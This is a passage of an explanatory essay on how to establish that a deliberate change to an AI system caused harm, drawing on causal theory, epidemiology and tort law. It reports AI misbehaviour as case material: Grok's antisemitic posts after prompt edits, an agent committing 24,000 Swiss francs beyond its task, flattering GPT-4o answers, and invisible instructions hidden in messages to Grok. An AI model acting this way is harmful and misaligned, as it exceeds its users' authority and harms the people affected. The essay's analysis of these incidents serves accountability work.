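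- AC3: no smaller part of X satisfies the other two conditions. This strips out irrelevant extras. Otherwise, if dropping a match caused a fire, then dropping a match and sneezing would count as a cause as well.

When W is empty, AC2(aᵐ) is the but-for test. Otherwise, it can find causes that the but-for test misses, because it holds the variables in W at their actual values. As Halpern puts it, "what matters is what happened in the actual situation." In the clinic example, we set A to 0 and hold B at 0, its actual value, because the automatic update never installed anything. Then H = max(0, 0) = 0, so the manual switch is a cause. The waiting update, R = 1, is not a cause, because setting R to 0 leaves A at 1 and the patient gets the bad answer whatever else we hold fixed.

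The earlier definitions let the investigator set the variables in W to values they never had, for example by supposing that Billy does not throw. That freedom alone would make almost anything a cause, so those definitions also required that the harm still occur in the imagined situation when the candidate keeps its actual value. Under the 2001 version, loading a gun that nobody fired could count as a cause of a death from a different gun. The 2005 version tightened the condition to exclude that case.

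### Three changes, any two of which are enough

The definitions lead to different conclusions in cases that should be common with AI systems, because developers often put several changes into one release. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a real example, but an invented one is easier to follow because everyone can agree on how it works.

A pharmacy chain runs an assistant that sends customers to a pharmacist when they describe worrying symptoms. One update contains three component changes:

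- A: the system prompt asks for shorter answers.
- B: new post-training rewards a reassuring tone.
- C: a search component gives more weight to customer reviews.

The change has three components, A, B and C, and each makes the assistant a little less likely to mention the pharmacist. The company's engineers rebuild every combination and find that referrals continue with any one component but stop with any two. Let A, B and C each equal 1 when that component is present and 0 when it is absent, and let H = 1 when the assistant fails to refer a customer who needed a referral. Then H = 1 if A + B + C ≥ 2, and H = 0 otherwise.

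In the first case, the company drops C before release, so A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0. The sum is 2 and the referrals stop. If A were 0, the sum would be 1 and the referrals would continue. The shorter answers are therefore a but-for cause, and so is the reassuring tone, because setting B to 0 would also reduce the sum to 1.

Now suppose that all three components are deployed. Setting A to 0 lowers the sum only from 3 to 2, so the assistant still fails to refer the customer. The same is true of B and C, so no component is a but-for cause, even though the assistant has one more fault than before.

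Halpern's 2015 definition gives a different result. No component is a cause on its own, because the other two are present and holding either at its actual value keeps it present. Setting both A and B to 0 reduces the sum to 1, so the referrals return and AC2(aᵐ) holds for the pair. AC3 also holds, since neither A nor B satisfies AC2(aᵐ) alone. The pair A and B is therefore a cause, as are A and C, and B and C. All three together are not a cause, because AC3 excludes any group that contains a smaller group satisfying AC2(aᵐ).

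Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, each component is a cause by itself. We can show this for A by supposing that C is absent. The referrals then stop if A is present and continue if A is absent. The further condition is also met, because with A present the referrals stop whether or not C is restored. The NESS test gives the same result, since A and B are a sufficient set that actually existed and A is necessary to that set.

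| Test | A and B released | A, B and C released |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | A; B | None |
| NESS | A; B | A; B; C |
| Halpern–Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | A; B | A; B; C |
| Halpern, 2015 | A; B | A with B; A with C; B with C |

The definitions conflict less than they seem to. Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the 2015 definition is a cause under both earlier ones, and suggests that these parts often correspond to what people ordinarily mean by "causes". Unlike the earlier definitions, the 2015 one also shows how much of the update the company would have had to leave out. Here its causes are pairs of changes, so an engineer would know to remove two. An engineer who learned only that A, B and C were all causes might roll back A and expect the problem to disappear.

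An investigation that removes one component at a time may find that no removal restores the referrals, leading the company to announce wrongly that none of its changes was responsible. Testing the whole update first avoids this error. If a single decision released all three components, a variable U can represent it, with A = U, B = U and C = U. Setting U to 0 removes all three components and restores the referrals, so the decision to release the update is a but-for cause. The harder analysis is needed only to find out which components mattered, or when different people decided on different components.

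Read literally, Section 27 of the Restatement leaves this case out, because it covers acts that would each have been enough alone to cause the harm, and none of the three components would have been. Judges seem to have imposed liability anyway for acts that do harm directly, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists liability where any two of three or more factors suffice. The pharmacy's changes are harder to classify because they did harm by stopping a referral that would have protected the customer.

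The 2015 definition gives unwieldy answers when an update has many components. In Halpern's example, a candidate wins an election 11–0 when six votes would have been enough. Any six of the eleven voters together count as a cause, so there are 462 causes. If an update changed eleven components and any six would have been enough to cause the harm, the record should state the rule ("any six of the eleven") instead of listing every combination. How much responsibility each component or its author bears is a matter of degree, and Halpern gives a numerical measure of it.

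### Things that nobody did

Many complaints about a deliberate change concern omissions, such as the company's failure to test it or warn anyone. The model can include omissions too. In the garden chain case, let P = 1 for the short prompt, T = 1 for testing in Portuguese, and H = 1 for the injury. If a test would have exposed the gap and the chain would have fixed it, then H = P × (1 − T). With P = 1 and T = 0, the edit and the missing test are both but-for causes of the injury.

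Too many omissions pass this test. Anyone could have tested the assistant in Portuguese, including a rival chain, a consumer magazine or a student, and if any of them had done so and reported the gap, the customer would have been safe. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss the same equation in a story about flowers that die in a heatwave because a neighbour did not water them. If that neighbour's failure to water the flowers caused their death, so did the same failure by every other neighbour on the street.

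Philosophers disagree about such cases even though they agree on all the facts. Helen Beebee and Michael Moore deny that omissions are causes. David Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer accept them as genuine causes, and Phil Dowe and Ned Hall give them a secondary status. Sarah McGrath's answer depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers.

Halpern and Hitchcock's proposal can represent all four positions. It adds to the model a ranking of possible situations by how normal they are. To show that something was a cause, one must then describe a situation without the harm that is at least as normal as what happened. If the neighbour had promised to water the flowers, a situation in which she did so is more normal than the actual one, so her failure counts as a cause. A stranger's failure to water them doesn't count, because a situation in which a stranger watered them is less normal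 than the actual one.

On McGrath's view, the garden chain's missing test counts as a cause if its own release policy required testing in every language its customers use. The student's failure to test does not count, because nobody expected the student to test. McGrath's view is the most useful of the four for investigators, since they can often look up duties in a release policy, a contract, a regulation or a public promise.

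"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and Halpern and Hitchcock allow both meanings. If hardly any company tests its assistant in Portuguese, then not testing is normal in the first sense, and the omission might not count as a cause of harm simply because it is common. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a similar problem with a neighbour who is known to be unreliable. They suspect that she is no less to blame, but that people would be less ready to call her a cause. An investigator does better to judge what is normal by written duties than by common practice, and to name the duty in the finding.

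If the alleged fault is a failure to warn, causation also depends on whether the person would have heeded a warning. Open Casebook's *Restatement (Third) of Torts on General v. Specific Causation* lists this among the things that are sometimes difficult to prove. The garden chain's customer follows warnings, but the rival chain's customer never read the answer and so would not have seen a warning in it.

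Omissions can also overdetermine a harm. Suppose a test team skipped the test that would have found a fault, and the release manager routinely approved updates without opening the test results. The release would have been stopped only if the team had run the test and the manager had read the results. Neither omission is a but-for cause, but under the 2015 definition the two together are a cause. Courts treat this situation much as they treat removed safeguards, mostly holding neither party liable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

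### Does the answer depend on who builds the model?

The result depends largely on which variables the investigator includes in the model, and critics have objected to this more than to any single verdict. A factor with no variable in the model cannot be a cause in it. If the investigator of the pharmacy's update includes no variable for the search component, for example, the analysis cannot identify that component as a cause.

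Describing the harm more precisely can also change the result. Suppose any two of the three components are enough to make the assistant leave out the referral, but all three are needed to make it tell customers they don't need a pharmacist. If the harm is "no referral", no component is a cause on its own when all three are present. If the harm is "told they don't need a pharmacist", each one is a but-for cause. Halpern accepts this and works through a similar case, in which a fire burns more fiercely when lightning and a match both start it. Including the intensity in the model suggests that the modeller cares about it, so the verdict ought to reflect it.

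Halpern's general reply is that disagreements about causes belong in the choice of model, where two investigators can compare their variables and equations and find exactly where they differ. The 2015 version of the definition also makes the result depend less on that choice. Under the earlier versions, whether a small polluter helped to kill the fish could depend on how much a larger polluter might have discharged but did not. The 2015 version uses only what the larger polluter actually discharged.

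That is a fair answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but it assumes that somebody can build the model. Enno Fischer's *Broken brakes and dreaming drivers* (2024; abstract on PhilArchive) argues that model-based definitions are viable in law only if suitable models of legal cases are available. That condition is hard to meet for AI updates. The pharmacy's equation came from trying all eight combinations of three components. An investigator with only the old and new versions has two of those eight, and ten components would have 1,024 combinations.

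A chatbot may answer the same question differently on two occasions, but the equations in Halpern's definition are deterministic. Halpern handles chance by putting it into the exogenous variables and assigning probabilities to contexts. The definition then gives a probability that the change was a cause, so the investigator is unlikely to reach a definite yes or no.

A deeper objection to normality is that if norms help decide what counts as a cause, causation starts to look subjective and value-laden, and blame seems to enter before anyone has established what happened. There is good evidence that norms do affect ordinary causal judgments. In an experiment that Halpern and Hitchcock describe, Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser told people about a receptionist who ran out of pens after a professor and an administrative assistant each took one. Only assistants were allowed to take pens. On a scale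 from −3 to +3, people gave 2.2 to the statement that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 to the statement that the assistant did, although the problem would not have occurred unless both had taken a pen.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave 50 people a story in which a user asks an AI system to make money and it does so by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the AI at 80 as a cause and the user at 42. In a second study, people who read a version in which the user had ordered the hacking rated the AI at 62 and the user at 82. When the story included the developer, people judged the developer highly causal and gave the user a smaller causal role. Because the stories were fictional, the results show how people assign causes but cannot establish what caused a real incident. They do suggest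 that an investigator who picks a single cause by instinct will partly be judging who misbehaved.

Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the objective part of causation is in the equations, which the ranking does not change. In their view, picking out actual causes after the event is a practical activity, tied to responsibility and to finding something to correct, so norms belong in it. They add that people can defend or criticise a choice of norms with reasons. They also say that the norm has to be identifiable before anyone judges the causation. A rule like "don't cause problems" is therefore useless, because nobody can tell whether a party broke it without first deciding what caused the problem.

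In an incident investigation, it seems best to use only the equations to determine whether an update, an edit or a removal was a cause. Investigators should use norms only for omissions, because the list of causes would otherwise never end, and they should state in the finding which norm they used. A reader who rejects the norm can then drop the omission and keep the rest.

Any of these definitions may later be replaced. Halpern says he knows no convincing way to show that a definition is right, so he tries to show that it is useful. The tests agree on every positive act that passes the but-for test against a sensible baseline. Where they disagree, the investigator can report the causal structure ("any two of these three") and let readers choose which word to apply.

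### Questions for each candidate cause

1. What exactly did someone do or fail to do, who was it, and when?
2. What is the baseline, and could that party really have kept to it?
3. Under the baseline, with everything that did not depend on the candidate left as it was, would the harm still have happened? If not, the candidate was a cause, subject to question 6 if it is an omission.
4. If the harm would still have happened, what would have produced it? If it was a backup that never acted, hold the backup inactive and ask question 3 again.
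5. If other factors were active at the same time, what is the smallest group, including the candidate, whose joint removal would have prevented the harm?
6. If the candidate is an omission, which duty, policy or promise made the missing act the normal thing to do, and would the act have changed the outcome?
7. Does the answer change with a different baseline or a more exact description of the harm? If so, what are both answers?

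## Finding the effect of a change in the evidence

All of those tests depend on what would have happened under the baseline, which nobody can observe. Sometimes it is easy to infer, as it was for the garden chain and for Tessa. It is much harder to infer when the harm often has causes unrelated to the system. People become depressed or stop eating whether or not a company has changed its chatbot, so one person falling ill after an update is weak evidence that the update caused the illness.

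### Could it, and did it?

Courts have faced the same difficulty with drugs and chemicals, and they split it into two questions. General causation is whether something can cause a kind of harm, and specific causation is whether it caused a particular person's harm. For a deliberate change, the general question is whether the change raised the rate of a harm among users, and the specific question is whether it caused a particular user's harm.

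In *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter of a manual for American judges, Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) explain that epidemiologists, who study disease in populations, investigate only whether something can cause a harm. A claimant has to prove both that it can and that it did in their case. An expert who rules out every other explanation for a user's breakdown has still not shown that the update caused it, unless there is separate evidence that such an update can cause breakdowns. Green and colleagues accept that statistics aren't always necessary, because a well-understood mechanism or close timing can be enough, as it often is with physical injuries, and the Tessa case is much like that.

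The Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) is now in its fourth edition. Its epidemiology chapter keeps much of the earlier text, according to Tortini's *The 4th Reference Manual's Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* (2026), a law blog post critical of the manual.

### The excess fraction

Suppose a companion app gives its chatbot a new personality. In the six months before the change, 4 of every 100,000 users were hospitalized for a mental health crisis. In the six months after, 10 were. The relative risk, RR, is the rate after the change divided by the rate before, so RR = 10/4 = 2.5. If the old rate would have continued without the change, 4 of the 10 crises would have happened anyway and the other 6 are excess.

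Excess fraction = (rate after − rate before) / rate after = (RR − 1)/RR = 1.5/2.5 = 60%

If nothing distinguishes one of the ten patients from the other nine, 60% is a first estimate of the probability that the change caused that patient's crisis. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, a probability above 50%. The excess fraction passes 50% when RR passes 2, so some American courts look for a doubling of the rate. In its 1995 *Daubert* ruling on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, a federal appeals court held that the plaintiffs had to show that mothers who took it were more than twice as likely to have children with limb defects, as quoted in Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*.

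Other courts treat the doubling as one piece of evidence among several. The arithmetic supports this, because other evidence can raise the probability of causation above 50% even when the rate has not doubled. Suppose the rate had risen only from 4 to 6.4, an excess fraction of 37.5%. Suppose also that half of the original 4 crises followed a job loss, that none of the excess ones did, and that the claimant had not lost a job. Excluding the 2 job-loss cases leaves 4.4, of which 2.4, or about 55%, are excess. Green and colleagues make the same point with a genetic cause that a doctor can rule out.

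Averages can mislead in the other direction too. Suppose the garden chain finds that injuries among its users rose from 4 to 10 per 100,000 after it shortened its answers. The rate went from 4 to 64 among the tenth of users who write in Portuguese and stayed at 4 among everyone else. The overall excess fraction is 60%, but it is 94% for users who write in Portuguese and zero for the rest, so an investigator who applied the overall figure to either group would be wrong.

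### Why 60% may be too low

The excess fraction counts only people who would have escaped the harm for the whole period without the change. It leaves out a user who had a crisis in March and would otherwise have had one in May. But the change caused the March crisis, just as Suzy's rock broke a bottle that Billy's was about to break.

Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, distinguish the excess fraction from what they call the etiologic fraction, the share of cases in which the exposure played any causal part. In their example, 24 people develop leukaemia within twenty years of exposure to a nuclear weapons test, and 18 would have done so without it. The excess fraction is therefore 6 in 24, or 25%. The etiologic fraction depends on how the radiation acted. If it caused mutations in six people and did nothing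 to the rest, the etiologic fraction is also 25%. If it brought every case forward by five years, it contributed to all 24, and the etiologic fraction is 100%. The excess fraction is still 25% in that case, because only the six people who fell ill in the last five years would otherwise have been free of leukaemia when the period ended.

The data are identical in both versions, so a larger study couldn't distinguish them. Only knowledge of how radiation causes leukaemia could show which version is correct. Greenland and Robins therefore conclude that a court using the excess fraction as the probability of causation gets an estimate "biased against the plaintiff".

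So for the companion app, 60% is a minimum if the two rates are right and the user is typical. A change that protects some users while harming others also makes the fraction too low. If the new personality prevented 2 of the original 4 crises and caused 8 new ones, the rate would still be 10, but the change would have caused 80% of the crises.

An RR above 2 is good evidence for a claimant, but an RR below 2 is not, by itself, evidence against the claimant. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, reaches the same conclusion. Green and colleagues note that the defendant owes less if the change only hastened a harm than if it caused one that would never otherwise have happened.

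The length of the period also matters. Greenland and Robins point out that rabies killed everyone who developed it in the nineteenth century, yet its excess fraction for death over 120 years is zero, because they would all have died by then without it. An investigator should fix the period before looking at the numbers.

If a harm never occurs without the change, its rate before the change is zero and every case afterward is excess. The medical equivalent is a signature disease such as asbestosis, which by definition only asbestos can cause. Tortini objects that this moves the uncertainty to the diagnosis, since doctors often can't tell asbestosis from other scarring of the lungs. "Grief over a removed companion" has the same weakness. Only a removal can cause it, but someone first has to decide whether a user's depression is that grief or something else.

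### Tests during release

In an A/B test, the company assigns users at random to the old or the new version and compares the two groups over the same weeks. News events, holidays and school exams affect both groups alike, so apart from chance, any difference comes from the new version. Comparing the months before a change with the months after requires assuming that nothing else changed. An A/B test is the best evidence of general causation, but only for outcomes that the company measured.

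Rare harms are hard to detect this way. With 20,000 users on each version of the companion app, the expected number of crises is 0.8 on the old version and 2 on the new one. In about one such test in three, the old version would show at least as many crises as the new one, even though the new one is two and a half times as dangerous. A company can instead measure something more common, such as how often the chatbot fails to offer a crisis number, but then it needs separate evidence that these failures lead to crises.

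A test may also measure the wrong thing. If the outcome is how much users like the answers, a chatbot that flatters them will probably do well, so a good result is no evidence that a change was harmless. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that users may reward answers for being agreeable rather than correct. They also quote OpenAI's explanation that the components of the GPT-4o update it rolled back in April 2025 "had looked beneficial individually".

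In a staged rollout, the company gives the new version to a small share of users and then to more. If the harm rises in each group when that group gets the new version, a single outside event is unlikely to be the cause. The evidence is weaker than that from an A/B test if the groups differ, for example because volunteers or users in one country got the new version first.

Rollouts and A/B tests leave a record of who had which version and when, which is useful for specific causation. If a user's account still had the old version on the day of the injury, the new version's answers to that user can't have caused it.

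### Rollback as a reversal test

Doctors sometimes investigate a suspected drug reaction by stopping the drug to see whether the symptoms ease (dechallenge), then giving it again to see whether they return (rechallenge). Green and colleagues cite a 1999 case in which an American appeals court approved an expert's testimony that relied partly on such tests, although there were no epidemiological studies. Rolling back an update to an AI system is a kind of dechallenge, so if harmful answers stop within hours of the rollback, the update probably caused them.

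The inference has limits:

- A rollback usually reverses everything in the update, so it cannot identify the component responsible.
- Companies tend to roll back while they are also adding filters and while journalists are writing about the problem, and either can change what users see or do.
- Some harms don't reverse. A user may stay depressed after the company restores a companion, and this doesn't show that the removal was harmless.
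- The rollback may be incomplete, because a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations can still be drawing on ones it had under the newer version.

A company can complete the test by rerunning the same conversations on saved copies of both versions, since repeating a harmful release on its users would be irresponsible. The reruns also give the most direct evidence about one person's case. A chatbot's answers vary, so each copy needs many runs. Suppose the new version gives the dangerous answer in 40 of 100 runs and the old one in 2. The excess fraction for that answer is (40 − 2)/40, or 95%, which is the probability that the change caused the answer. Whether the answer caused the injury depends on what the user did with it.

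### Grok, July 2025

Ablation means removing one part of a system at a time, such as a single instruction, and rerunning the same inputs to see whether the behaviour disappears. An xAI update had revived old instructions in Grok, and the company used ablation to find out which of them caused its antisemitic posts. xAI's statement, which the web page *groks instructies* reproduces, lists eleven of these instructions. They reached the public @grok bot on X at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, and xAI switched the bot off sixteen hours later.

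xAI's engineers ran ablations and other experiments and blamed three of the eleven instructions, which Willison (2025) also quotes. The first told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending "people who are politically correct". The second told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply as a human would, keep the reply engaging and not repeat what the post had already said. According to the company, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values to give an engaging answer, and to follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones.

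On this account, users' posts were also a cause, since they supplied the hateful material and the instructions made Grok copy its tone. Many of the worst replies probably would not have occurred without both. According to Engadget, Elon Musk's explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", but xAI itself attributed that compliance to the update. Ezell and colleagues' framework covers both kinds of cause, distinguishing system factors, such as prompts and the code around the model, from contextual factors, such as what users type.

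xAI then deleted the eleven instructions and reran simulations of the posts and threads that had set Grok off. That is a well-designed check, because it combines a reversal with identical inputs. But the statement gives no rates: it doesn't report how often Grok produced such replies with all eleven lines, or with each one removed. It also leaves open whether any one of the three lines would have been enough, which xAI could have settled by testing every combination, as the pharmacy chain's engineers did.

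The prompt line about politically incorrect claims could also explain the bot's behavior. It appeared on 6 July on GitHub, where xAI publishes Grok's prompts, and WSJ's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* reports that it was removed on the night of 8 July. Both changes had therefore been reversed by the time the bot recovered, so the recovery can't separate their effects.

thezvi, in *No, Grok, No*, a commentary from before xAI published its account, doubted that this line alone could have had such an effect. The post suspected fine-tuning, a form of further training, and quoted an observer who had noticed a much larger edit two days earlier. That edit removed lines telling Grok to be cautious about X posts and search results. Only the public bot misbehaved, while the private version of Grok seemed normal. This counts against retraining as the whole explanation, unless the two versions ran different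 models.

An ablation tests only the parts that someone chooses to remove. To separate the effects of the July changes, xAI would have needed to run the same threads with and without the eleven instructions, under both the older and the newer published prompt. Timestamps would also help, because the update can't have caused any post made before 11 p.m. on 7 July.

### Counts that rise for other reasons

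Outsiders can rarely run such tests and often have only a rising number of reports. A dangerous change, more users or more attention can each cause the same rise. In each of the last three rows of this invented example, reports rise from 8 to 20.

| Situation | Users | Harms per 100,000 | Share of harms reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1,000,000 | 4 | 20% | 8 |
| The change is dangerous | 1,000,000 | 10 | 20% | 20 |
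| The app has more users | 2,500,000 | 4 | 20% | 20 |
| Newspapers cover the app | 1,000,000 | 4 | 50% | 20 |

Dividing by the number of users removes the effect of growth, but time spent on the app is harder to adjust for. If the new personality makes people talk to the chatbot for twice as long, and longer use leads to more crises, the extra hours are part of how the change does harm. Dividing by hours of use would then remove some of the effect being measured. If hours were already rising before the change, that rise is a separate cause. The same question of whether the change increased use applies to figures for one person, such as those in the Raine family's complaint against OpenAI.

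Press coverage can affect how many people complain, so reviewers need a measure of harm that doesn't depend on complaints. They can take a random sample of conversations from before and after the change and mark the harmful answers without knowing which version produced them.

Public databases can't supply the missing numbers. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) gathered 487 public records of incidents involving AI agents, systems that act through software tools, in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They warn that the records include neither the number of systems in use nor comparison systems, so nobody can calculate failure rates or causal effects from them. The share of records with real harm also depends heavily on how the incidents became public. Real harm occurred in 87 of 92 records of failures that no attacker had triggered, but in only 2 of 199 from responsible disclosure, which consists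 mostly of researchers reporting vulnerabilities. A year with many such disclosures will therefore look safer than a year with few.

### What only the company holds

Most of the evidence that could settle these questions belongs to developers and deployers. Ezell and colleagues sort it by the kind of cause it can reveal. They wrote about agents, but much of their list applies to any chatbot.

- Activity logs hold the system prompt, the user's messages, any outside material the model received, its written reasoning and its answers, with times and version identifiers. They show whether the harmful behaviour occurred and what came before it. Written reasoning isn't always a faithful account of how the model reached its answer.
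- Change logs should record the data, feedback and training methods behind each new version, along with changes to the surrounding code. The Grok fault was in that surrounding code, so a history of the model alone would have missed it.
- To rerun an incident, investigators need the exact model and system version and settings such as the temperature, which controls how much answers vary. In serious cases, they may need secure access to the system itself.

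Public databases have almost none of this information. Logs may also disappear. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also had agreements with some approved customers to store nothing unless the law required it. A family that learns after six months what a chatbot told a relative may find that the company has deleted its copy of the conversation. The first step in any investigation is therefore to ask the company to preserve the logs and the old version of the system.

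Users should save the whole conversation with its date and any identifier, which OpenAI can use to find the matching logs. Screenshots are weaker evidence because they may not show everything that prompted a reply. For example, thezvi points out that messages to Grok could contain invisible instructions.

Investigators usually can't get internal warnings about a change either, unless a court orders the company to produce them or an employee comes forward. An engineer's message that the new prompt drops safety warnings in Portuguese, for example, would give investigators a specific mechanism to test and direct evidence that the company could have foreseen the harm, though it wouldn't prove that anyone was hurt.

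## Which causes carry legal responsibility

Proving that a change caused a harm doesn't settle who should be legally responsible for it, because almost every harm has many causes. The customers who complained about the garden chain's long answers were but-for causes of the poisoning, since without their complaints nobody would have rewritten the prompt. The firm that made the cleaners and the manager who hired the prompt's author were also but-for causes, but no court would make them or the customers pay.

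The law therefore applies a second test, called proximate cause or scope of liability, to pick out the factual causes connected closely enough to the harm to justify liability. Judges can agree on every event in a case and still disagree about which causes meet this test, as they did in the best-known American decision on the subject.

### Harm within the risk

Two guards on the Long Island Railroad were helping a man jump onto a moving train when they knocked a package out of his arms. It held fireworks, though nothing about its appearance showed this. The fireworks exploded, and the shock threw down scales at the far end of the platform, injuring a passenger, Helen Palsgraf. In *Palsgraf* (1928), New York's highest court rejected her claim by four votes to three. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that the guards could not have foreseen any danger to someone standing so far away, so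 they had breached no duty to her. Judge William Andrews, dissenting, thought that careless people owe a duty to anyone they injure. He wrote that the law stops tracing consequences at some point, but only out of "practical politics".

The *Wagon Mound* case (1961) concerned what kind of damage might follow from carelessness, whereas Cardozo's concern was who might get hurt. A ship's crew carelessly let furnace oil escape into Sydney Harbour. It drifted to a wharf where welders were working, hot metal set fire to some cotton waste floating in the oil, and the wharf burned. The trial judge found that the crew could not reasonably have known that such oil would burn on water. Under an older English rule, a careless party was liable for every direct consequence. The Privy Council in London, then a final court of appeal for Australian cases, abandoned that rule and limited liability to the kind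 of damage that the party could reasonably have foreseen. That limit covered fouling of the wharf by the oil but excluded the fire.

The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire sued separately and won with better evidence of what a ship's engineer would have known. A finding about foreseeability therefore depends on the evidence presented. An investigator who sees a company's internal messages may reach a different conclusion about what was foreseeable from one who has read only its press release.

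Under Section 29 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, which states the modern American rule, a party is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made its conduct wrongful. In the Restatement's example, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. Handing over the gun was careless because she might have shot someone. The gun's weight broke her toe, and an empty gun would have done the same, so the hunter isn't liable for that injury.

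Suppose a court decides that the garden chain was careless after all to shorten its answers without testing them in Portuguese. The edit was careless because a customer might miss a warning, which is how the poisoning happened. Now suppose another customer finds the short answer unhelpful, drives to the shop to ask a person, and crashes on the way. The edit is a but-for cause of the crash, but the chain isn't liable for it, because the risk of putting more cars on the road isn't what made the edit careless.

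### How general a description?

The risk rule requires someone to describe the risk, and the result depends on how general the description is.

| Description of the harm | Could the garden chain have foreseen it? |
|---|---|
| Some customers will get hurt | Yes, like anyone who gives advice about chemicals |
| Short answers will leave out a warning, and a customer will breathe in something poisonous | Yes |
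| Warnings will disappear in Portuguese but not in English | Probably not |
| This customer will mix these two cleaners in a closed shed | No |

All four rows describe the same accident. Almost every harm would be foreseeable under the description in the top row, and almost none under the one in the bottom row, so whoever chooses the description largely decides the case.

Courts don't usually require a defendant to have foreseen the exact sequence of events. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into a manhole that workmen had left unattended, and the lamp exploded and burned him badly. He won because anybody could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though nobody could have foreseen an explosion. A year later, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, a cover slipped into a vat of extremely hot liquid, which erupted a minute or two later and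 burned a worker. The defendants might have foreseen a splash, but the English Court of Appeal treated the eruption as something different, and the worker lost. It is hard to state a rule that explains both results, since both victims were burned by something hot that had been handled carelessly. The Restatement's commentary leaves it to the jury to judge how generally to describe the harm.

An investigator can sensibly describe the risk in the most general terms that somebody could have acted on before the release. "Some customers will get hurt" is too general for a reviewer to act on, but "short answers may leave out warnings" suggests a test, and the reviewer can then ask which languages the test should cover. If the company wrote a risk assessment, its wording is the best place to start, because somebody chose it before the accident.

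AI systems make the problem worse, since a developer can't predict which particular false or dangerous answer a model will give. Yao (2026) writes in *Acting with AI* that proximate cause then risks becoming a legal fiction that courts apply in hindsight. One reply, which Yao credits to the legal scholar Anat Lior, is to describe the risk more generally. People in the industry know that models sometimes behave in ways their makers did not want, so such alignment failures are foreseeable as a class, even if nobody could have predicted a particular failure.

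Yao accepts the reply in part. If a class of failure was foreseeable, that can establish that a developer owed users a duty of care, but it doesn't help to divide the fault when several parties could have foreseen it. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The developer knew that agents sometimes overstep, and the user could have guessed it. Since both could have foreseen the general risk, foreseeability can't determine which of them should pay more.

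Yao instead proposes finding the point in the log where the agent left its assigned task, and asking whose job it was to prevent that. The Davos user chose the goal and left the means to the agent, much as a client does with an independent contractor. So the fault lies mainly with whoever let the agent commit large sums without asking, unless the user had knowingly given it that power. That seems right for Davos. But Yao admits that nobody has yet tested the method against court decisions, and it is particularly weak when the harm comes from a deliberate change. The log of one conversation can show that there was no confirmation step, but showing that the developer had removed it the week before requires a comparison with the earlier version.

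### When a user acts in between

An intervening act is a later choice by someone else that comes between the change and the harm. In older decisions, courts often asked whether such an act "broke the chain" of causation. Section 34 of the Restatement applies the risk rule again, so the later act does not remove liability if the risk of it was part of what made the earlier conduct dangerous. If a bank drops an identity check and a thief empties an account, the thief's free and criminal choice does not remove the bank's liability, because the check was there to prevent such thefts.

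The same reasoning applies to misuse. Suppose a company switches off a filter that blocked requests for help planning attacks, and a user then plans one with the chatbot. The attack falls within the risk that made the change careless, provided the filter would have stopped this user. If the filter had never covered such requests, the change made no difference, and the dispute is about the design of the chatbot as a whole. The suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is closer to this second case. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned, and that it had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the shooting.

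American courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that ended the legal responsibility of anyone whose earlier conduct had contributed to it. The main exceptions were defendants who had custody of the person, such as hospitals and prisons, and those whose conduct had caused a state of mind in which the person could no longer control the suicidal impulse.

The leading decision on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer, aged 14, began using Character.AI, an app for conversations with fictional characters, in April 2023. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted to it and believed he was in love with one of the characters. His therapist didn't know about the app and blamed social media. His parents took his phone away in February 2024. Five days later he found it,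 exchanged last messages with the character and killed himself. The court was deciding whether to dismiss the case before any evidence came in, so it had to take Garcia's allegations as true.

The companies argued that they owed Setzer no duty. Garcia conceded that they never had physical custody of him, and the court found no authority for her suggestion that control over the app could substitute for custody. But under Florida law, anyone who creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk" of harming others must take care to reduce it. Garcia had alleged that the companies knew of such risks and were in a position to control them, and the court found that, on those allegations, releasing the app was enough to create a duty.

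That is foreseeability at a very general level, and it leaves open the harder question of proximate cause. Under *McCain v. Florida Power*, the 1992 Florida Supreme Court decision behind the rule, duty depends on whether the conduct created a broad zone of risk, while proximate cause depends on the specific facts of how the injury came about. The *Garcia* court settled duty at the pleading stage but did not decide whether Setzer's suicide, or anything his parents did or didn't do, limited the companies' liability.

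The court came closest to addressing causation when it considered whether a warning would have made any difference. The defendants said Garcia should have alleged that she usually monitored her son's use of technology or read the warnings that come with software. The court knew of no rule requiring her to allege that. Her allegation that she would have kept him off the app if she had known the danger was enough for the time being.

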